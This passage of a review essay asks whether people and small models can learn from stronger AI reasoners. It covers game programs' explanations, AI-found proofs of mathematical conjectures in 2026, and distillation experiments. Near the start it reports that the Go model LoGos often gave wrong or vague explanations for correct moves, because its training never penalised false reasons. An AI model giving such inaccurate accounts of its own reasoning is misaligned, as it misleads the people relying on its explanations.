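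Strong amateurs judged 226 of LoGos's answers. They considered 218 of the moves correct (96.5%), but only 125 of the explanations (about 55%). They found another 61 explanations ambiguous and 40 wrong, and 37 of the wrong ones accompanied correct moves. LoGos sometimes misused Go's technical terms, of which there are more than 600. Other explanations were too vague to be wrong, such as a remark about "establishing strong positional influence" early in the game. The training rewarded LoGos for its moves and estimates, so nothing directly discouraged it from giving a false reason for a good move.

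The chess model QUEEN has a similar weakness. Bhaskar and colleagues found that its recommended move avoided a serious mistake in 97% of ordinary positions, but its full predicted line of play was free of mistakes in only 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol graded QUEEN's explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly, and they averaged 2.76. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much weaker player but averaged 3.61, although it was grading its own explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute QUEEN's low score to its training, which improves its analysis of moves but cannot teach it to describe patterns it has never seen described.

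As with QUEEN, nobody tested whether people learned from LoGos's explanations. Most evidence that people have learned strategies from superhuman game programs still comes from settings where they studied the programs' moves.

### What makes a strategy spread

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy will change what people do if people rarely find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. Poker fits this account well. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat some of the world's best players, partly by making enormous bets, sometimes around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. According to Noam Brown, who led the project and is quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the professionals lost heavily even though they received a record of the program's hidden cards every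 day, and very large bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. People could copy the basic idea at once, although using it well means choosing the right hands and moments.

People may also reject a strategy that they understand and believe to be better. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. When it played Germany, usually a land power, it built a navy and left its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who helped develop a related program, adopted a milder form of this opening and held his own against Diplodocus for a long time in a tournament. He told Dharna and colleagues that the full opening would probably improve his average result, but he does not play it, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might have won.

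This is only one player's account, but it suggests that a higher average score is not always enough to get people to adopt a strategy. In the network puzzle, the same moves always earned the same points, so a learner could see the benefit almost immediately. Diplodocus's opening depends on what France does, and a player might lose several games with it before the benefit became clear. In the simulation, too, better strategies died out when rewards were noisy.

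Feedback may also make explanations more useful. In their re-analysis of 74 experiments, Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better, by 0.30 standard deviations, when people received both explanations and the correct answers, although this estimate was uncertain. It did worse by 0.31 when they received explanations without the answers. The experiments also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause, but people who see the correct answers can learn which explanations to trust. Go players get such feedback whenever they study with a program, because it can evaluate any move they try.

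When a machine's strategy is not in a form that people can copy, its results can still spread. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Scientists can use its predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold.

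## Whether mathematicians come to understand proofs found by AI

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, and mathematicians then had to make sense of the answers. These cases amount to a natural experiment on whether stronger reasoners can teach weaker ones, since in each case a machine had found something that people had failed to find. The results ranged from a three-line formula to a library of 17 million lines.

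| Result | Announced | What came out | What people had managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 20 July | A short formula | An explanation by the next day |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | A proof, among 377 results | Number theorists had unpacked it by 19 October |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Early November | A proof with a computer check | Four experts had written an exposition by 8 November |
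| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 17 million lines of computer-checked proof | Verified in a day, but still not understood in late November |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Two papers with computer checks | An expert could name the main steps after a day |

Most of these results came with a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A formal proof is a certificate, so people can rely on it even if its author reasons far better than they do. The mathematician Terence Tao uses "digestion" for the slower work of absorbing a proof into what mathematicians understand and use.

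### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Such a rule is locally one-to-one if two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. A spiral ramp in a car park has this property when seen from above. Two nearby points on the ramp appear in different places, but a point on the second floor can lie directly above one on the first. According to the conjecture, a rule of this kind that is locally one-to-one everywhere is, unlike the ramp, one-to-one overall.

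Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 20 July that he had found with the company's model Fable. Tao went through it the next day on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The rule turns three numbers x, y and z into three others. If u stands for 1 + xy, the outputs are:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

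2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm that the rule is locally one-to-one, you calculate its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each input. If the determinant were zero somewhere, nearby inputs could give the same output, but it is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the other checks take only a little longer.

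These calculations show that the conjecture is false, and nobody has to trust the AI to accept them. But they leave it surprising that such a rule exists. In a general rule of this degree, 1,329 terms of the determinant would have to cancel, with only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 terms, apparently a slip, and counts the 120 coefficients of only one of the three formulas.) Someone who had checked every figure would still not know why the rule works or how to find another.

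### What digestion adds to a correct answer

Tao's explanation starts from multiplying polynomials. The cubic t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 has the roots 1, 2 and 3, so it is the product of a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways:

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6)

(t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3)

(t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

Multiplication is not one-to-one, because different pairs of factors can produce the same cubic. But if we also know that the linear factor was close to t − 1, we can tell which pair produced it. Multiplication is therefore locally one-to-one, like the ramp, as long as the two factors have no root in common.

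The rest of the work is to get the number of inputs and outputs right. A linear factor at + b and a quadratic factor ct² + dt + e have five coefficients between them, and their product has four. Tao needs three inputs and three outputs, so he imposes two conditions:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

The left side of the first condition is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so setting it to 1 prevents that. This also rules out doubling one factor and halving the other, which would change the inputs without changing the product. The second condition fixes the coefficient of t² in the product at 1, which leaves three outputs.

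Five unknowns and two conditions leave three free choices, but Tao still has to show that three unrestricted numbers can describe every allowed pair of factors without division. If a is not zero, the conditions determine d and e from the other three coefficients. If a is zero, the conditions reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e are free. Tao shows that these two cases join smoothly. When he writes out the multiplication in the new coordinates, he gets Alpöge's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable.

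The three mysterious inputs now have a meaning. They correspond to three ways of factoring t² − 1/4 that satisfy the conditions:

1 × (t² − 1/4)

(t − 1/2)(t + 1/2)

(−t − 1/2)(−t + 1/2)

The first number in each input is the coefficient a of the linear factor, which is 0, 1 or −1. Inputs will usually collide in threes, because a cubic usually has three different roots. A reader who has followed the explanation can also predict this, but would be unlikely to guess it from the original formula.

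Tao's explanation is incomplete, however. The second condition works for only one of the three types of restriction he could have placed on the cubic, and he writes that he lacks "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this. He can verify the step by calculation, as anyone can verify the original formula, but he cannot say why it had to succeed.

Another attempt explained much less. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that a symmetry and two simple conditions determine which combinations of variables appear in the formula. They took these conditions from the answer itself and describe the coefficients as an open problem, although Tao's construction produces them too.

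Tao had help from people who had already explained the example in more geometric terms, and from an AI chatbot, which he used to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. He is also among the world's best mathematicians, so his speed is weak evidence of how quickly others would have managed. A good test of transfer would be whether people who have read his account can construct a different counterexample, or make progress on the two-dimensional case, which was still open when he wrote.

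### Proofs that experts unpacked within weeks

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others, the number of primes up to n would typically differ from its expected value by about √n. According to the hypothesis, the actual number of primes stays about that close to the same value. OpenAI's results of 6 October included a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the difference to roughly n^(7/8).

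Konstantin Kakaes reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that number theorists had worked through the proof by 19 October. It introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. The people who worked through the proof therefore already knew most of its parts but not how to combine them, and recognising why a combination works can be far easier than finding it among all the others.

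The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November, which it found with an unreleased Claude model. The conjecture is that if a formula of limited complexity takes many yes-or-no inputs and its output varies enough, at least one input substantially influences the output. An ordinary computer can then simulate a quantum one on most random settings of the inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential input until the output is nearly determined.

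The computer scientist Scott Aaronson posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009 and showed at the time that it had this consequence. He could therefore use the new theorem immediately, but he had not yet understood its proof when he wrote about it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he believed the proof partly because of its Lean certificate and partly because human experts had gone over and understood it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had already written an exposition. How long this took is uncertain, because the company had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before the announcement and may have told others.

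For VP ≠ VNP, the readers had two written papers from the start, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The theorem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger determinants are fairly quick to compute, but the new proofs show that permanents are not. Anthropic's paper proves that the number of additions and multiplications grows at least as fast as

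e^(k(ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(k(ln n)^(1/3))

where n is the number of rows and k is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so no fixed power of n is enough.

A day after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) outlined both arguments in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, from "what little I understand so far". Both compress something in a highly nontrivial way and finish with diagonalisation, a standard way to construct an object that differs from every item on a list. Quanta Magazine's weekly column, *Transformation*, described the theorem on 3 December but not the reasoning behind it. Experts could evidently relate the proof to familiar methods before they could reproduce it.

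These cases show that mathematicians can often follow what an AI has found, but the cases are not a random sample. Quanta singled out the quasi-Riemann proof because experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. The evidence that experts understand these proofs also comes mostly from their own statements and the expositions they write. Nobody has tested the experts on held-out problems. Deriving new theorems from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would not be such a test, because someone could accept the hypothesis and derive them without understanding its proof.

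### Seventeen million lines about the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis and of a generalised version that covers related functions. He published only the Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Within a day, volunteers had verified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists what they established:

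- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
- Several separately written checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

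People need number theory to vet the theorem's statement, but the remaining checks don't depend on the theorem's subject. The volunteers could be certain that the hypothesis was true without learning why. At the end of their own statement, they look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

Reading the code would be an impractical way to learn the proofs. The table below is based on eight hours of reading a day, 250 days a year. It includes two shorter versions that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released with Claude on 25 November.

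| Version | Lines | At ten seconds a line | At one minute a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 24 years | 142 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 104 working days | 2.5 years |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 26 working days | 158 working days |

The shorter versions prove the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition passed all his checks on 26 November. The proof had shrunk by a factor of more than 200 in five days.

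Simple tidying could not have shortened the proof this much. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that a volunteer project that automatically deleted unused code could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. It also reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Much of the original code therefore restated mathematics that experts already know, in a form that almost none of them would want to read.

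Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality about sums over powers of primes, but then reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader can see from it how the argument proceeds, but still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

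### From a proof to standard theory

In Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture, solving a problem becomes a chain of five stages:

generation → verification → exposition → digestion and acceptance → standard theory

First someone has to produce a proof, then someone has to check that it is correct, and then someone has to explain it clearly enough for others to follow. In the fourth stage, other mathematicians absorb the result and begin to use it in their own work. In the last and slowest stage, they restate the result in its natural generality, find the right proof to replace the first one, connect the result to neighbouring ones and put it in textbooks.

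AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Tao expects a backlog, which he calls "proof indigestion", to build up at the later ones. In late November, the original Riemann proof had passed the second stage, and Rubinstein's guide was an attempt at the third. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof was moving from the third stage to the fourth.

Exposition can also fail by being too smooth. In Tao's experience, AI-written mathematics is nearly flawless in grammar and formatting, but often explains trivial points at length and covers the new and interesting parts too briefly. The long written version of the Riemann proof is an extreme case, as its first theorem began by noting that a number different from 1/2 must be either greater or smaller than 1/2.

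Human authors usually leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they clearly rewrote several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. If an AI polishes every step equally, readers lose this information and may get through the proof easily without learning much. As a young man, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covering it in frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

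This is plausible, and it fits the finding that people often overestimate how much they have understood. But the reader in Tao's example had exceptional talent and persistence, and many others may have given up on Bourgain's papers. Researchers could test the idea by giving some mathematicians a polished proof and others the same proof with the author's difficulties marked, then asking both groups to prove a related theorem.

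Models can also write better expositions than the 250,000-page version suggests. Tao describes a trial by the First Proof project, in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. On seven problems, at least one of four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

Even a clear text may not explain the proof that the computer checked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written one. In such a case, a successful Lean check establishes the theorem but does not show whether the written argument works.

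### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) think that an AI system that produces only a formal proof has not fully solved the problem. In *After Math*, they distinguish a logical notion of proof, which requires only that every step be valid, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. They think a genuine proof satisfies both. Before AI produced valid but unintelligible proofs, the two went together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated valid argument without first understanding its main ideas.

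Their standard also excludes some human work. An intelligible argument with gaps can hold a field back, because people cannot safely build on it and may get little credit for completing it. De Toffoli and Duede give the example of William Thurston's geometrization theorem, a major insight that he published without sufficiently complete proofs. A formal proof can solve the problem of a readable proof that is too hard to check, which is why Thomas Hales and others formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

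After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added an argument about trust in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They point out that people normally don't have to take anyone's word for a proven theorem, because in principle they can check the proof themselves. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can also repeat the Lean checks, but they would learn only that the proof passes, while someone who checks an intelligible proof sees why the theorem is true.

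One difficulty with their definition is that intelligibility depends on the reader. Several experts understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof when Aaronson himself did not yet understand it. If one capable reader is enough, the Riemann derivation could become a proof once somebody understands it, without any change to its text. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this and say that a community achieves a solution over time.

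Tao's position is close to theirs. He thinks that mathematicians should regard a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it, and that authors should publish only results on which they could give a clear, expert-level talk. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, agrees that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, but expects them to manage this, probably over several years.

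The two sides agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that nobody yet understands the whole argument. Their disagreement over the word "proof" matters mainly if it affects whether anyone does the remaining work of understanding it. Tao worries that such work may not get done. In a post of 3 September, Tao (2026) argued that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier-Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already have methods that work, so the answer itself would change little for them. Most of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it.

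### The gap, the length or the lack of explanation

Mathematicians did not struggle for long with the quasi-Riemann proof, although they had been unable to find it, which suggests that the capability gap is not the main obstacle. For the Riemann hypothesis, the gap in background knowledge may matter more. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that on a first look the proof seems to use the full power of two large modern fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Few people know both well. Several specialists could divide the work, but each might then understand only part of the proof.

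Length also makes proofs hard to understand, though the shortened editions suggest that much of it was avoidable. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Citing a known theorem takes one line, while building it from scratch may take thousands. An AI can also lengthen a proof by repeating a pattern instead of naming it, so a logically equivalent but much clearer proof may exist. But comprehensibility depends on more than size. The formula that refuted the Jacobian conjecture is very short, yet it was baffling until people explained it in terms of factoring, an explanation that takes far more space than the formula.

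The best evidence on effort comes from three results that Alpöge released on the same day, all with heavy use of AI. Tao ranks them by how well digested they were:

- A proof, with Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, that solutions of the Euler equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time. It had a human-readable paper.
- A similar proof for the Navier-Stokes equations, with Buckmaster. The general strategy was clear, but the paper still needed proper writing.
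- The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean.

The order matches how much work people had put into explaining the proofs. For related results in September, Tao (2026) reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking AI-generated arguments into an acceptable form, and that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him by phone. The three problems also differ in difficulty and in the mathematics they need, so the effort spent on explanation may not account for the whole difference. Tao considers it an advantage that the Riemann proof has a human author whom others can question. Alpöge guided the project and knows its strategy, but he says he is still learning some of the mathematics that Claude supplied.

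For another comparison, *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) published a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. It appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. The manuscript reflects 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). The Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Masullo was to spend another year polishing it at Stanford before it was announced.

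The draft has 940 pages, and the compact Lean edition would have somewhat under 1,300 by Jay's rough conversion, so their lengths are comparable. Mathematics of this length normally takes a long time to understand, whoever produces it. If a leading expert needs months for a manuscript by a person who can answer questions, it is not surprising that nobody understood the AI proof within days.

People can read the manuscript's argument but cannot yet rely on it, which is the reverse of the problem with the Lean proof. Torres notes that about eight hours after posting the manuscript, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Conrad described it as still "undergoing major revision", in remarks quoted by the blog Number 10 in *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (2026). Alpöge's proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true for the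 cases the Lean code covers, but it does not repair any faults in the manuscript's argument.

The evidence therefore suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of explanations, and of people with the time and background to write them, rather than ideas that people cannot grasp. This shortage could be severe. If three experts needed two weeks to unpack each of OpenAI's 377 October results, the work would take one person about 45 years, and only a few specialists could do any given part of it. AI systems can share the work, as they did with Rubinstein's guide and the shortened editions. Some researchers also work through an AI's ideas before publishing them. Aaronson describes a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The main ideas came from an OpenAI model, and the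 three researchers then checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

Tao doubts that AI can take over the later stages completely, because other mathematicians have to absorb a result for themselves. He suggests that mathematicians give less credit for proving a result first and more for exposition, refereeing and writing standard accounts.

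## Whether small models learn best from the strongest models

Comparing teachers is easier when the students are language models than when they are people, because a mathematician who has read one explanation of a proof can't forget it before reading another. Researchers can make identical copies of a small model, train each copy on a different teacher's output, and test all the copies on the same held-out problems. They can also choose how large the gap in ability between teacher and student is.

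Training a small model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and companies use it because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Experiments have found many cases in which a stronger teacher did not produce a better student, so a wide gap in ability may be an obstacle to teaching even between machines. How much these cases matter in practice is disputed.

### Copying probabilities and copying reasoning

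In the older form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains the benefit with a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier gives "BMW" almost all of the probability, but it gives "garbage truck" far more than "carrot". The probabilities therefore contain information about which things look alike that the label "BMW" lacks.

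Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for answer a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. The divergence is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.2 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.4, or about 0.10. It would be zero if the teacher and student agreed exactly. For a language model, the answers are the possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and training repeats the comparison at every position in a text.

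Very small probabilities hardly affect this sum, so the student learns little from a confident teacher. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the teacher gives the BMW a probability of 99%, the truck 0.99% and the carrot 0.01%, setting T = 2 changes these to about 90%, 9% and 1%.

In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 after learning from a large network that made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected its overall bias against answering "3". The large network's probabilities for the other digits had indicated how much each one resembled a 3.

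In the newer form, the student trains on the teacher's written chains of thought. The teacher solves thousands of problems, researchers usually discard the solutions with wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the text of the remaining solutions. This works even if the owner keeps the teacher's output probabilities private.

### Stronger teachers with worse students

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then made the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, its probabilities became harder for the student to match. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the cause is a difference between teacher and student in capacity to learn, which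 depends on both size and how well training can adjust the student.

The best teacher may also depend on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models that the company Mistral trained with help from its larger ones. In pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, the small models learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In later training, they benefited from a more capable teacher, Medium 3.1. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that in pretraining, students can even learn from teachers weaker than themselves.

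### Shorter reasoning for smaller students

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether chains of thought from the best reasoning models make the best lessons, as many people expected. They used ten student models and 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They compared short solutions with long ones, in which the teacher reflects on its work and reconsiders. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions.

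| Student, with parameters in billions | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
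| Qwen2.5, 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and all five larger ones did better with long reasoning. The evidence about the teacher's size is weaker, because only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher. Some differences are also tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.67 points, which is nearly the whole difference for the Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters.

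Mixing long and short reasoning, or solutions from large and small teachers, worked better than using either kind alone. The Qwen student with 3 billion parameters scored 45.9 when trained on one part long reasoning to four parts short, and 45.8 when trained on one part large-teacher solutions to four parts small-teacher solutions.

Li and colleagues suspect that small students struggle partly because they know too little mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics coped better with long reasoning and the large teacher than a general model of the same size.

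### Whether the effect survives a realistic comparison

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated part of this experiment and added the students' scores before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse, so the original experiment had mostly compared which training data did less harm.

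They also objected that Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed a strong teacher's advantage on hard problems. They further objected that some students were larger than their teachers, although distillation is usually meant to produce a smaller model.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, on which the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Each teacher contributed every problem it had solved, and all the students were smaller than their teachers. Distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size and on 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning.

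Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks on which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost this advantage with larger ones. They found this pattern on eight of the 11 tasks when they compared teachers by size, but on only two of the 10 when they compared them by length of reasoning. Where one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. The researchers conclude that people should first check that distillation helps, then prefer the better teacher if the difference is large.

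The better teacher's advantage came mainly from the number of problems it solved. On two tasks it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions. When the researchers gave both groups of students the same number of correct solutions, most of the advantage disappeared, so the better teacher's reasoning was apparently not much easier to learn from.

The task counts are uncertain. Each test had only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated four tasks with three random seeds, they found no capacity gap that was consistent across the runs.

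### Matching the lesson to the student

A larger comparison also found that a teacher's score is a poor guide to how well its students do. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students with each of 11 teachers, repeating the training three times for every pair. The teacher with the highest score, 92.3%, was not the best for any student. The smallest student reached 34.2% with a teacher that scored 82.5%, but only 29.6% with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 91.1%. Every student did worst with a teacher that scored 72.7%, so a lower score did not guarantee a better teacher either.

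Yang and colleagues propose that a good lesson is unexpected but not too strange. For each token in a solution, they record the student's probability for it and its rank among all the tokens the student might have written next. They then calculate:

rank–surprisal ratio = average rank / average of −ln(probability)

A lower ratio is better. If the student ranked every token first and gave it a probability of 90%, the ratio would be about 9.5, and the student would have little to learn. If it ranked every token second, with a probability of 10%, the ratio would be about 0.9. If it ranked every token fiftieth, with a probability of 0.1%, the ratio would be about 7.2, and the text would be too unfamiliar. The ratio predicted the students' results well, with an average correlation of 0.86. Yang and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development" in psychology, the range of tasks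 that a learner can manage only with help.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether students can follow a solution. They took 1,000 correct solutions, showed students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and had them finish it four times.

| Student's parameters | All solutions | Solutions easy for the smallest student | Solutions hard for the smallest student |
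|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | | |
| 4 billion | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

A correct solution can therefore be of little use to a small student, which may fail to finish it even when much of the work is done. The percentages include problems that the students could have solved alone, so they do not measure how much the teacher's reasoning helped. The contrast between easy and hard solutions may also be slightly exaggerated, because some of the smallest student's failures were probably due to chance.

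The smallest students also gained most from matching a teacher's probabilities. On olympiad problems, this raised the 0.6-billion-parameter student's score by 4.3 percentage points and the 1.7-billion student's by 2.6, but did not improve the 4-billion student's. A written solution shows only one way to continue at each point, while the probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to continue in other ways. *Beyond Imitation* suggests that these alternatives matter most to a student that has few ways of reaching the answer.

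### Rewriting a solver's reasoning for a learner

Reasoning models are trained to reach correct answers, not to be easy to learn from. Their chains of thought often include attempts they later abandon. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, trained a model to rewrite such reasoning for a particular student.

The rewriting model is given a problem and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and produces a new version of that reasoning. Its reward is higher when the student can easily predict the new version without seeing the original. The new version must also lead the student to predict the same answer as the original did. The reward is zero if the new version still contains an abandoned attempt or mentions that it is a revision. Luo and colleagues used the trained model to rewrite 8,819 of 30,000 solutions and left the rest unchanged because they had found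 no abandoned attempts in them.

| Student and type of test | Before training | Original reasoning | Partly rewritten reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion: mathematics | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion: other subjects | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: mathematics | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: other subjects | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
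| Qwen2.5, 7 billion: other subjects | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |

The rewriting improved every student's mathematics by about 2.4 points. The original reasoning severely damaged the Qwen student's performance in other subjects, and rewriting less than a third of it prevented this. Careful rewriting may not have been necessary for that benefit, because the student scored 70.5 in other subjects when the researchers instead replaced the same solutions with new ones written by the untrained version of the rewriting model. But it scored only 51.5 in mathematics, so the careful rewriting does seem to have helped there.

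Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, separated teaching from solving. They gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher both a problem and its solution, and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. The teacher's reward rose if the explanation made the solution more probable to a student model, and fell if the steps were improbable to a student that had not been given the solution. This penalty discouraged the teacher from simply repeating the solution.

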